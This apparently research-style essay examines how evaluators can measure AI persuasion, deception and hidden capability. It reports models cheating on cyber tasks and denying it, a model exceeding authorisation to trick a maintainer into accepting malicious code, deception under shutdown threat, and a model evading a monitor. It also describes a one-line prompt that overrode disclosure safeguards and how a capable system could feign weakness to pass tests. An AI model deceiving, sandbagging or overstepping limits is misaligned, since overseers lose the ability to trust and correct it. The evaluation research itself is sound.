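*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google's "exploratory" critical capability level for manipulation. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google's experiments with volunteers help it judge whether a model has reached that level, and they informed its judgement that Gemini 3 Pro had not.

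Kowal and colleagues criticise the evidence for that judgement. In Google's results, the odds that a person would switch sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were so wide that the test could not have confirmed even a large improvement. They conclude that the newer model was probably more effective. "Probably" is a little strong, because much of the measured difference may be due to chance, but they are right that the test gave Google little reason to believe the two models were equal. The study of 10,101 people does not show whether the newer model was more persuasive, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with flashcards and not with older models.

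More volunteers would narrow the error bars, but Google would still have to decide how large an effect on opinions about public transport corresponds to severe harm. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says Google is looking for ethical ways to test topics on which people hold deep personal beliefs.

### From the average volunteer to one guarded person

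An average shift of ten points among volunteers may be a poor guide to whether an AI system could persuade a bank official to approve a fraudulent transfer. The system might spend months on the attempt and know the official's history, and the official could go to prison for approving the transfer.

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in ten moved by a hundred. Even if everyone moves equally, the effect on behaviour depends on how close people already are to acting. Suppose people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and a conversation raises it by a third of a standard deviation for everyone. If half of them would have done it anyway, the share rises to 63%. If only one in 740 would have done it, the share rises to about one in 260. In the second case, the conversation nearly triples the number who act, but it will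 almost certainly fail to get any particular person to act.

The conversations in these experiments typically lasted between 9 and 14 minutes. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o was about 40% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message, so more contact helps at first. Nobody has measured whether a tenth hour still adds anything. A longer attempt would also give the system more information about the person. Personal information had a small benefit in these experiments, but it came mostly from a short questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence about what a system could do with years of somebody's messages.

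**Repetition.** The effects fade. In the same study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no lasting effect on donations. But a persuader can try again. If each conversation moved a person ten points and 40% of any shift survived each month, the total shift just after each conversation would level off at about 17 points with monthly conversations and about 50 with weekly ones. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. People might get bored or suspicious, or they might come to trust the system more. An experiment could test this, but none of these studies repeated the same attempt on the same person for weeks.

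People lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. When Akbulut and colleagues asked for money, the model's advantage over flashcards shrank to between one and ten percentage points. The three domains already differ too much to extend that trend in a straight line to a prison sentence. All the evidence on costly actions comes from people who could lose no more than a few pounds, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a system could achieve when more is at stake.

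**Selection of targets.** Volunteers have agreed to talk to a stranger about politics, and the wariest people never sign up, so the average published effect overstates the danger to a well-chosen guard, such as a wary official. It may understate the danger to the public, because a fraudster can approach many people and needs only a few to comply. In the bell-curve example, approaching 100,000 people would produce about 250 extra victims, although nearly everyone would refuse. A fraudster can also drop the people who resist and spend more time on those who respond.

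People may guard against persuasion differently when they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. An official deciding on a bank transfer may still be more careful than someone deciding when to exercise.

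The laboratory results have no obvious counterpart outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as powerful as the studies suggest, we should see the effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that turning persuasive ability into influence may be hard. One plausible reason, given by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, is that few people will spend 14 minutes in a political discussion unless somebody pays them. The lack of visible effects is decent evidence against a large effect on public opinion so far, but weaker evidence against fraud or pressure on individuals, which the people responsible would try to hide.

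### Whether persuasion has a low natural limit

Some researchers think human nature sets a low limit on how persuasive anything can be. If so, a system far more able than any human at other things might be only slightly better at changing minds, and evaluators would have less to fear from what their tests miss.

One argument for a low limit is evolutionary. People who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so humans probably evolved to judge what others tell them by what they already know and how much they trust the speaker. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have defended versions of this view. Its defenders can add that a person doesn't need to out-argue a clever persuader, because refusing to listen, waiting a day or asking a friend works however clever the persuader is.

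The experiments give the evolutionary argument mixed support. Participants in the contest with debaters were very bad at noticing falsehoods: the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied. But they had no reason to check, since a mistaken opinion had no consequences for them. The argument predicts the most resistance when a mistake has serious consequences, and evaluators have the least data on those cases.

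The other argument is that people's decisions depend on their mood, their family, the news and many other things that a persuader can neither see nor control. If this noise accounts for most of the variation in people's decisions, extra skill soon stops helping, just as even a perfect player often loses a game with a lot of luck. The small benefit of personalisation is consistent with this, because it suggests that the same arguments work about equally well on most people. But it could also mean that current models are simply bad at tailoring their arguments. Noise also limits a single conversation more than a long campaign, in which the persuader can wait for a better moment.

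The successes of exceptional humans, often cited against a low limit, don't show that extreme persuasion works on a person chosen at random. Cult leaders and con artists have talked people into giving up their savings, their families and sometimes their lives, and a few players of the AI-box game have persuaded determined gatekeepers to let them out. But a cult leader keeps the few who respond, and we rarely hear about the many who walked away. The experiments found no exceptional persuaders among the human debaters, who differed little from one another. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, four below the AI average. But a short text chat with a stranger may give a gifted manipulator little chance to use their skill.

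The AI systems' lead is evidence that elite humans had not reached the limit of persuasion, at least in this format. A change in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o added 3.5 points, and the reward model made weak systems much stronger. Such gains from training seem unlikely if persuaders were already at the limit. The evidence from scale is weaker. Persuasiveness was still rising with model size, but by only 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in compute across all the models, so scaling alone would take a long time to make systems dramatically more persuasive.

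Persuasion also shows signs of diminishing returns. Across the groups in the debaters' contest, it rose with the logarithm of the number of factual claims. AI systems made about 37 claims in a conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and were 4.2 points less persuasive. If the pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would require about 115 claims, or eight a minute for 14 minutes, which few people could take in. An AI system that relies on supplying more information may therefore be close to its limit, but a system that found another method might not be.

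The evidence so far is consistent with a low limit on persuasion in one short, information-heavy conversation, but it is weak evidence about any other kind of attempt. To distinguish between the two views, evaluators could test each new generation of models on the same issues with the same kind of volunteers, making a serious effort at elicitation. If the effect stayed at around 15 points through several generations, while the models improved at everything else and participants still had room to move on the scale, that would favour a low limit. The case would be stronger if months of contact added little and the effect vanished as complying required participants to give up more.

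The case for a low limit on AI persuasion would be weaker if persuasive effects grew steadily across generations of systems, if a new training method doubled them, or if a system often obtained major commitments from people whom the evaluator had picked at random and warned beforehand. One dramatic success with a self-selected volunteer would not be enough, because both sides already accept that some people can sometimes be talked into almost anything.

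## Testing deception when the judge can be deceived

People who have fallen for a lie don't know it, so if an evaluator asks them whether the system deceived them, they can report only the lies they noticed. Volunteers in a persuasion experiment, by contrast, can usually score it themselves, because people know whether they have changed their minds.

Suppose two systems each tell one lie to each of 100 volunteers. The clumsy system fools 50 of them and the skilled one fools 95. If the volunteers are also the judges, the test records 50 lies from the clumsy system and 5 from the skilled one, so the better liar looks more honest. It may even look as honest as a system that never lies, because suspicious people sometimes accuse someone who is telling the truth. If 5 of the 100 volunteers wrongly accuse an honest system, it gets the same result as the skilled liar, and the likelihood ratio between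 them is 1. This is the *unseen-success problem*. Judges can't report lies that fool them, so a test that relies on their reports misses the deceptions that matter most.

### Adding someone who knows the truth

An evaluator can avoid the problem by having a third party score the test. The third party knows the truth, sees what the system told the target, and learns what the target believed afterwards. For example, a system that knows the result of a safety inspection might report on it to a factory manager.

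| Inspection | System's statement | Manager's belief | Manager's verdict | Third party's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | "It passed" | Passed | Honest | Successful deception |
| Failed | "It passed" | Failed | Lie | Failed deception |
| Failed | "Every machine I checked was fine" | Passed | Honest | Successful deception, with no false statement |
| Passed | "It passed" | Failed | Lie | False accusation |
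| Passed | "It passed" | Passed | Honest | Honest |

The manager gives the verdict "honest" three times but is right only once. The statement about the machines is true if the system skipped the broken one, so a third party who only checked statements against the facts would miss that deception too. Detecting it requires a record of what the manager believed.

The third party also needs a comparison group, because some managers will have false beliefs whatever the system does. If 30% of managers who hear nothing assume that a failed inspection passed, and 80% assume so after talking to the system, the conversation raised the false-belief rate by about 50 percentage points. Asking managers whether the system lied may make them suspicious, so it is better to give them a decision that depends on the inspection result, such as whether to restart the machines.

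Evaluators can sometimes check a system's answers against a record of what it did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked. The institute knew the denials were false because it already knew about the cheating. An interviewer who had only the models' answers might have thought most of the models were honest.

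### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have run three-party tests on people for decades, in which some volunteers tell truths and lies and others judge which are which without special equipment. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time when guessing would have given 50%. The judges recognised 61% of the truths but 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Since they also called 39% of the truths lies, an accusation of lying had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Most of these judges were assessing strangers and had no other evidence, so an auditor with access to the accounts should do better.

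People do about as badly with chatbots. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two AI systems, one of which had instructions to deceive them, and then tried to pick the deceptive one. In 415 sessions during a three-day public trial in Italy, they chose correctly 56.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. The deceptive system gave shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, but the players did not use these clues. Their poor results are therefore better evidence about the players than about the system's skill at deception. The players also averaged only between four and five exchanges per session.

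Programs trained to spot lies in text now beat human judges, according to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026). In that study, people and a language model rewrote statements to fool such a program. The model was better than people at making lies look truthful, although the human rewrites lowered the program's accuracy more overall. The model's advantage with lies matters more for evaluating deception, since a deceiver rarely needs to make a true statement look like a lie.

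### Passing for human

A Turing test is a deception test in which the organisers serve as the third party, because they know which participants are machines. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 142 people played a communication game with a partner and then said whether they thought the partner was human. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Partner | Share who believed the partner was human |
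|---|---|
| Model with the default prompt | 12% |
| Model with a prompt to seem humanlike | 59% |
| Real person | 84% |

The prompt made far more difference than most model upgrades would, so an evaluator who tried only the default would have greatly underestimated the model. But only 39 people played with the humanlike version, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 73%.

A perfect imitation would not score 100% in this experiment, because players doubted one real person in six. If half of the partners had been human and half humanlike models, players would have been right about 62% of the time, which is better than guessing but much worse than the 86% they would have managed against the default version. Once a model scores 84%, about the same as real people, its score can't show whether it could also fool more careful judges.

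Evaluators can get more careful judges by recruiting people who know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI system used someone's message history to impersonate them in a chat with two of their friends, while the real person took part too. The researchers did not mention AI to the friends until after the game, and first asked whether they had suspected it, because a question such as "was your partner human?" would have revealed that AI might be involved. The researchers also ran the game with human impersonators for comparison. Even an evaluator who is bad at impersonation could make this test harder by choosing closer friends or allowing longer conversations.

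### Getting secrets out of people

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the AI Security Institute, describes a deception experiment in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to work out what others are hiding. Participants had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI system, but Gausen reports that the models were "superhuman" at extracting secrets from them.

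This design can detect successful deception even when the player never notices giving the secret away, because the evaluator knows the secret and can check whether the model obtained it. The incentive also makes the players better stand-ins for real guards than volunteers who lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

But a model could obtain a secret without deceiving anyone. It might pass as human, persuade a player who had already guessed that it was an AI, or just be good at piecing together hints. In *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025), the Center for Autonomy at UT Austin reports that models playing the board game The Chameleon against one another worked out the secret word about 87% of the time but were poor at keeping secrets. Gausen defines deception as deliberately misinforming a user, which is narrower than getting a secret out of one.

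An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking players afterwards what they thought their partner was and having another model guess the secret from the players' messages alone. If the second model did just as well, the first model's lies probably contributed little.

The talk doesn't give success rates, identify the human players in the comparison, or specify how much participants stood to lose. "Superhuman" could therefore mean that the models succeeded a few percentage points more often than untrained volunteers, or far more often than professional interrogators. The result is good evidence that models can beat some people at this task, but an evaluator can't use it to place the models on a scale of ability.

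### Deception to order

In many of these experiments, the evaluator told the system to deceive. Success then shows that the system can deceive people like those it was tested on, but not that it would deceive anyone without being told to.

If a system deceives someone on instruction, its success still sets a lower bound on its ability, because the same lie would have worked just as well if the system had thought of telling it. But the bound covers only what the system did itself. If the evaluator supplied a false identity and a cover story, the system has shown only that it can deceive with that much help. A system acting on its own would also have to notice that a lie would be useful, keep its story straight, and hide the lie from its developers, who already know about it when the system is told to lie in a test.

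Tests for misuse should often tell the model to deceive, since a criminal can do the same. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a study of romance scams in which people chatted with a human and with an AI system, without knowing that either was an AI. The models had safeguards that should have made them disclose that they were AI. One sentence in the prompt, telling them to have a realistic conversation without revealing this, overrode those safeguards.

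A system's tendency to deceive can vary greatly with its situation. *Lying to Win* (2026) measured deception in games about everyday objects. In one set of results, the rate was zero when nothing threatened the model, and also zero when the instructions defined what counted as losing. Under a threat of shutdown, the rate ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the type of object, although the highest figure came from only six versions of the game. An evaluator who left out the threat would have seen no deception and might have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of it.

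Frequent deception is not evidence of skill either. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent in a group knew which room was deadly. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its games as the informed agent, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Yet the outcomes varied little.

The clearest recent case of a model deceiving people without being told to was an accident. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge that summer. It went beyond what the institute had authorised and tried to persuade a real person, the maintainer of an open-source project, to accept malicious code. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that models from two companies adopted false identities. According to Civil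 Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute said that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, but that the institute's own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The incident is good evidence that a system may try to deceive people when a lie would help with its task, but much weaker evidence of how well it can deceive them.

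### Checking a deception detector

A reliable detector of deception would make the human judge less important. One common design is a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and classifies each reply as honest or deceptive. To test a probe, researchers need replies they already know to be honest or deceptive.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack confidently labelled examples of *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The label depends on what the system believed and wanted, so a record of the facts is not enough to assign it. The paper gives three reasons why the examples that researchers construct may not be strategic deception.

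An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, without knowing what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something similar. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that was trained to summarise loan applications for a second model and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically instead. This fooled the monitor, but the model may only have acquired a habit. To tell a habit from a plan, researchers can change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play, and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

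**Role-play.** In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but added stage directions about its ramrod posture and professional calm, so it seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. It rarely gave those answers for prompts from real users.

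In another test, a user said that the right answer to a biology question would help them build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A system trying to deceive the user would have left out the explanation, unless it was bad at deception.

Researchers often call a model's reply a lie if it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. But when Smith and colleagues gave Gemini instructions saying it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instructions had changed what Gemini believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

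Researchers still construct labels in this way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on replies to true-or-false questions, and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This rules out simple ignorance, but a model that deceives because it was told to may not be in the same internal state as one that deceives for its own purposes.

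Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem, and find them useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, and ignore its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could rely on the model's written reasoning, where a plan to deceive is often explicit. This works for many current models. However, it labels every unwritten plan as honest, and a detector trained on these labels may learn only to recognise talk of deception.
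- They could train a belief into a model and then train the model to hide it. But they would have to check that the model had really acquired the belief, which is harder if it conceals it well.
- They could study agents at work, whose actions may contradict what they say. Real tasks also offer more innocent explanations for the contradiction.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic ones. It might, but without examples of strategic deception nobody can check.

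A later experiment suggests that the last hope is risky. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning and behaviour on new tasks. They then tested four detectors. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse.

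Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained accurate, scoring 82% averaged over lies and honest replies. If it was equally accurate on both, its verdicts had a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, far higher than the 1.2 for people. But Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which favoured this judge. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

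The labelling problem affects tests of ability much less than it affects detectors. If an evaluator orders a system to mislead people and counts their false beliefs, it doesn't matter whether the system was scheming or playing a role, because a fraud victim would lose the same amount in both cases.

### What a weak judge can still do

Weak judges can safely be the targets in a deception test, as long as someone else knows the correct answers. A credulous volunteer is easier to deceive, but the evaluator can still count the volunteer's false beliefs accurately. If the system improves until it fools everyone, the test can't measure any further improvement, but the evaluator will see the perfect score and know that the test has become too easy.

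A test that relies on the judge's suspicions becomes less informative as a system gets better at deception, while its results become more reassuring. Suppose reviewers read transcripts without access to the facts, and catch 40% of a current system's lies but only 2% of its successor's. If both systems lie 100 times, the number of detected lies falls from 40 to 2. The reviewers would see the same fall if the new system had almost stopped lying. User ratings of honesty have the same weakness, and so does asking a system whether it lied when nobody can check the answer.

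Evaluators can find out when this has happened by planting lies among the transcripts. The planted lies should be as convincing as the system's own, so the obvious way to produce them is to instruct the system to deceive. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted lies and find 3 others, the system probably told about 10 lies of its own, assuming those were equally hard to spot. If they catch none of the planted lies, they are probably missing at least 97% of lies of that quality, so their failure to find any is almost no evidence that the system is honest. However, the system could deliberately write the planted lies badly to make its reviewers seem reliable.

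## What a weaker evaluator can recognise

Weak evaluators can't tell good lies from honest answers, but they do much better on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, someone who could never cut a key can still see whether it opens a lock. On such tasks, an evaluator can confirm that a system has done something far beyond the evaluator's own ability.

### Checking an answer and finding one

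In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Work by the AI system Claude Fable had led to the counterexample. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, inputs that are close together always go to different outputs. The conjecture was that distant inputs must then go to different outputs too, so that one could always work out the input from the output.

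Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map, which turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different points, (0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5), go to (−0.25, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this. For example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some calculus, but Tao calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification".

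Finding the map was much harder. Tao calculates that the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Alpöge refuted the conjecture on 19 July. In an entry dated 20 July, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. By 21 July, according to Tao, somebody had found a geometric explanation of the map, but nobody had needed one to check that the map worked.

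The counterexample is strong evidence of ability, because a much weaker system would almost certainly not have produced it by luck. But Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so the lower bound applies to Claude Fable working with mathematicians, not necessarily to the system alone. Checking the counterexample shows only that it is correct. The evidence that it was hard to find comes from Tao's calculation and the failed attempts since 1939.

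A system's failure to find a counterexample before July 2026 would have shown very little about its ability, because nobody knew whether one existed. Evaluators would still face this problem in two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

Few results are as short as this one. For long proofs, mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge released no version for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematical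 library certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Their checks covered four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the conjecture?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Nobody has to understand the proof to answer these questions, and the answers don't explain it. Without Lean, readers have to look for mistakes themselves. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but someone then had to decide whether each one was real.

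Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before announcing results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result in fluid dynamics because Lean had not finished checking it. One reader of that blog post thought a misstated theorem was more likely than a bug in Lean. Another suspected that a swarm of AI agents might find a bug and exploit it. An evaluator testing a system that might cheat has to consider both misstated theorems and exploited bugs.

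### Moves that nobody can predict

Evaluation is harder when the evaluator has to judge a plan before seeing where it leads. A weaker chess player can't predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* calls this *Vingean unpredictability*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about minds greater than his own.

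The weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer expects the same moves from both programs, turn by turn, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. (Someone who could follow every line of play to its end couldn't hold both expectations, but nobody can do that in chess.)

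The observer should also interpret odd moves by the two programs in opposite ways. An odd move by Deep Blue is probably a good one for reasons the observer missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An evaluator testing a new system doesn't yet know which kind of player it is, so an odd move alone is little evidence either way. This uncertainty hardly matters in chess, because the evaluator can wait for the game to end, and anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate.

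People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and even a perfect opponent can only draw against them, so the evaluator knows the best result any system can achieve before testing it. But this limit applies only to play within the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The AI agents that pooled answers on a German wiki did something much milder, but they also used an option that their task was not supposed to include.

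An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't think through everything it might do. This is usually because it is more intelligent than they are, but Arbital notes that a less able system can also surprise people by searching options that humans find hard to explore. A surprising strategy is therefore weak evidence of high ability until it works.

An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts that the evaluator doesn't, and can use those facts in strategies that the evaluator wouldn't recognise as successful even after seeing them. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but not of an air conditioner. If someone showed them a sketch of one, without a demonstration or an explanation, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything.

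The same person would recognise success immediately if someone built the machine and switched it on. Under strong uncontainability, an evaluator therefore can't approve a plan in advance, but can often score it afterwards. This limit matters most when trying the plan would be dangerous, or when the result is hard to see or takes years to appear.

Evaluators can sometimes rule out a strategy without understanding it. An engineer doesn't have to study a perpetual-motion machine's design to know it will fail, because conservation of energy applies to every design. We know of no comparable law about what can change a person's mind.

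### Perception as a limit on judgement

Ahmed Mahran gives a more exact account of these limits in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. His partition theory treats perception as sorting inputs into classes. Two inputs are in the same class if an agent can't tell them apart, and the classes together form the agent's *partition*. For example, someone who is colour-blind may put a red apple and a green apple in one class, while most people put them in two. An evaluator's partition therefore describes its resolution, meaning the differences it can perceive.

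One agent is *finer* than another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can, and some that the other can't. The other agent is then *coarser*. Two agents may also each notice differences that the other misses, as a wine taster and a piano tuner do.

The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply to an input depends only on the class the agent puts that input in. If an agent can't tell two inputs apart, it gives both the same reply. An evaluator is also an agent, so this applies to its verdicts too.

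Mahran then defines an *echo test*. The evaluator sends an input, and the system passes if the evaluator can't tell the system's reply from that input. Mahran proves that no other test reveals more about which inputs the system can tell apart, as long as this evaluator has to be able to mark the test.

A finer system can pass this test while acting as a coarser one. It perceives the input as p, converts p into the evaluator's class h(p), and gives the fixed reply ρ(h(p)) for that class. The conversion is possible because each of the finer system's classes lies entirely inside one of the evaluator's. The system's behaviour then depends only on distinctions that the evaluator also makes, so it behaves exactly like a system that can make no others.

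A coarser system can't do the reverse. If it can't distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to give both the same reply, which can match at most one of them. An evaluator who tries both inputs will see it fail.

Suppose there are four inputs, all solutions to a mathematics problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is either 3 or 8. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so a reply passes if it has the same final answer as the input. Three systems take the echo test.

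| Input | System that sees everything but hides it | System that sees only the answer | System that sees only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 3 | Valid, 3 (pass) | Valid, 3 (pass) | Valid, 3 (pass) |
| Flawed, 3 | Valid, 3 (pass) | Valid, 3 (pass) | Flawed, 3 (pass) |
| Valid, 8 | Valid, 8 (pass) | Valid, 8 (pass) | Valid, 3 (fail) |
| Flawed, 8 | Valid, 8 (pass) | Valid, 8 (pass) | Flawed, 3 (fail) |

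The first two systems give identical replies, so nobody can distinguish them by their behaviour. The third is the only one to fail, even though it can spot flawed reasoning and the evaluator can't. An evaluator who took failure as a sign of hidden ability would accuse the wrong system.

A system that passes on every input makes at least the distinctions the evaluator makes, but the evaluator can't tell how many more it makes, so a pass gives only a lower bound. A failure shows that the system is missing some distinction only if the system was trying to pass. This is a problem for any argument that a system is safe because it failed.

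The theory is about telling inputs apart, not finding answers, so it is consistent with the Jacobian example, in which people confirmed ability far above their own. Someone who works through the formulas can distinguish a map that refutes the conjecture from one that doesn't. Claude Fable needed far more skill at searching, but it didn't need to make a finer distinction. Mahran allows an agent's tools to count as part of the agent, so a person with Lean is a finer evaluator than the same person without it, and can distinguish a valid 17-million-line proof from an invalid one.

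Passing the echo test doesn't prove that a system is competent. A photocopier would pass, because copying preserves every difference between inputs, but it can't do mathematics. If two inputs need different answers, a system has to tell them apart to answer both correctly, but telling them apart doesn't ensure that either answer is right.

The theory also assumes that an agent has no memory of earlier probes and always gives the same reply to the same input. A coarser system that replies at random might pass by luck, but its chance of passing on two inputs it can't tell apart is at most one in four. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing every time is less than one in a thousand. Memory is harder to deal with, because a persuader who remembers the last hour of a conversation fits the theory only if the evaluator treats the whole conversation as a single input,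 and there are far too many possible conversations to try.

Even without memory, an evaluator can be sure of exposing a coarser system only by trying both inputs in a pair that the system confuses. A random sample of 100 from a million possible inputs has about a one in 100 million chance of including both members of a particular pair. Most weak systems confuse many pairs, so an evaluator would usually catch them much sooner, but a system that confuses only one pair could pass almost any test.

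Mahran proves that a perfect imitation of a coarser system exists, but not that the finer system could work it out. To do so, the finer system would have to know how the evaluator perceives each input and what the coarser system would reply. An adult might pass as a seven-year-old in a short note, but would probably struggle to reproduce a real child's spelling mistakes over fifty pages. Even if the adult got them wrong, only an evaluator who knew what a child's mistakes look like would notice.

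### Help for a weak judge

Evaluators can overcome some of these limits by working together. In the four-input example, suppose a second evaluator reads only the reasoning. Together, the two evaluators can distinguish all four inputs, which neither can do alone. The system that sees everything can now prove that it does by repeating each input exactly. If it keeps giving its old replies, it will fail on the two flawed solutions, just as the system that sees only the answer does. The test is harder, but the evaluators still can't tell whether the system is hiding something.

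Another evaluator can add a distinction only by detecting a difference that the others miss. Suppose each of five judges misses 30% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all five will miss the same error only about once in 400 times, but if they all miss the same errors, the panel will still miss 30%. Asking one model five times is closer to the second case, since repetition can average out random slips but can't reveal an error that the model can't detect. Mahran cites evidence that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a panel of them may also help less than its size suggests.

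Evaluators can combine several sources of information, just as they can combine several judges. If an AI agent reports that it ran 100 safety tests but a server log shows three, an evaluator who compares the two will notice the discrepancy. Mahran proves that a system that controls one source can hide only what every other source misses. This result holds only if the evaluator checks that the sources agree and the other sources stay accurate whatever the system does. Asking the system to explain its report does not add an independent source, because the system writes the explanation too.

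Strong models can also help a weak judge by criticising each other's answers. In *debate*, they argue in front of the judge so that one might point out mistakes the judge would otherwise miss. In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and to help little or not at all when the judge could see everything.

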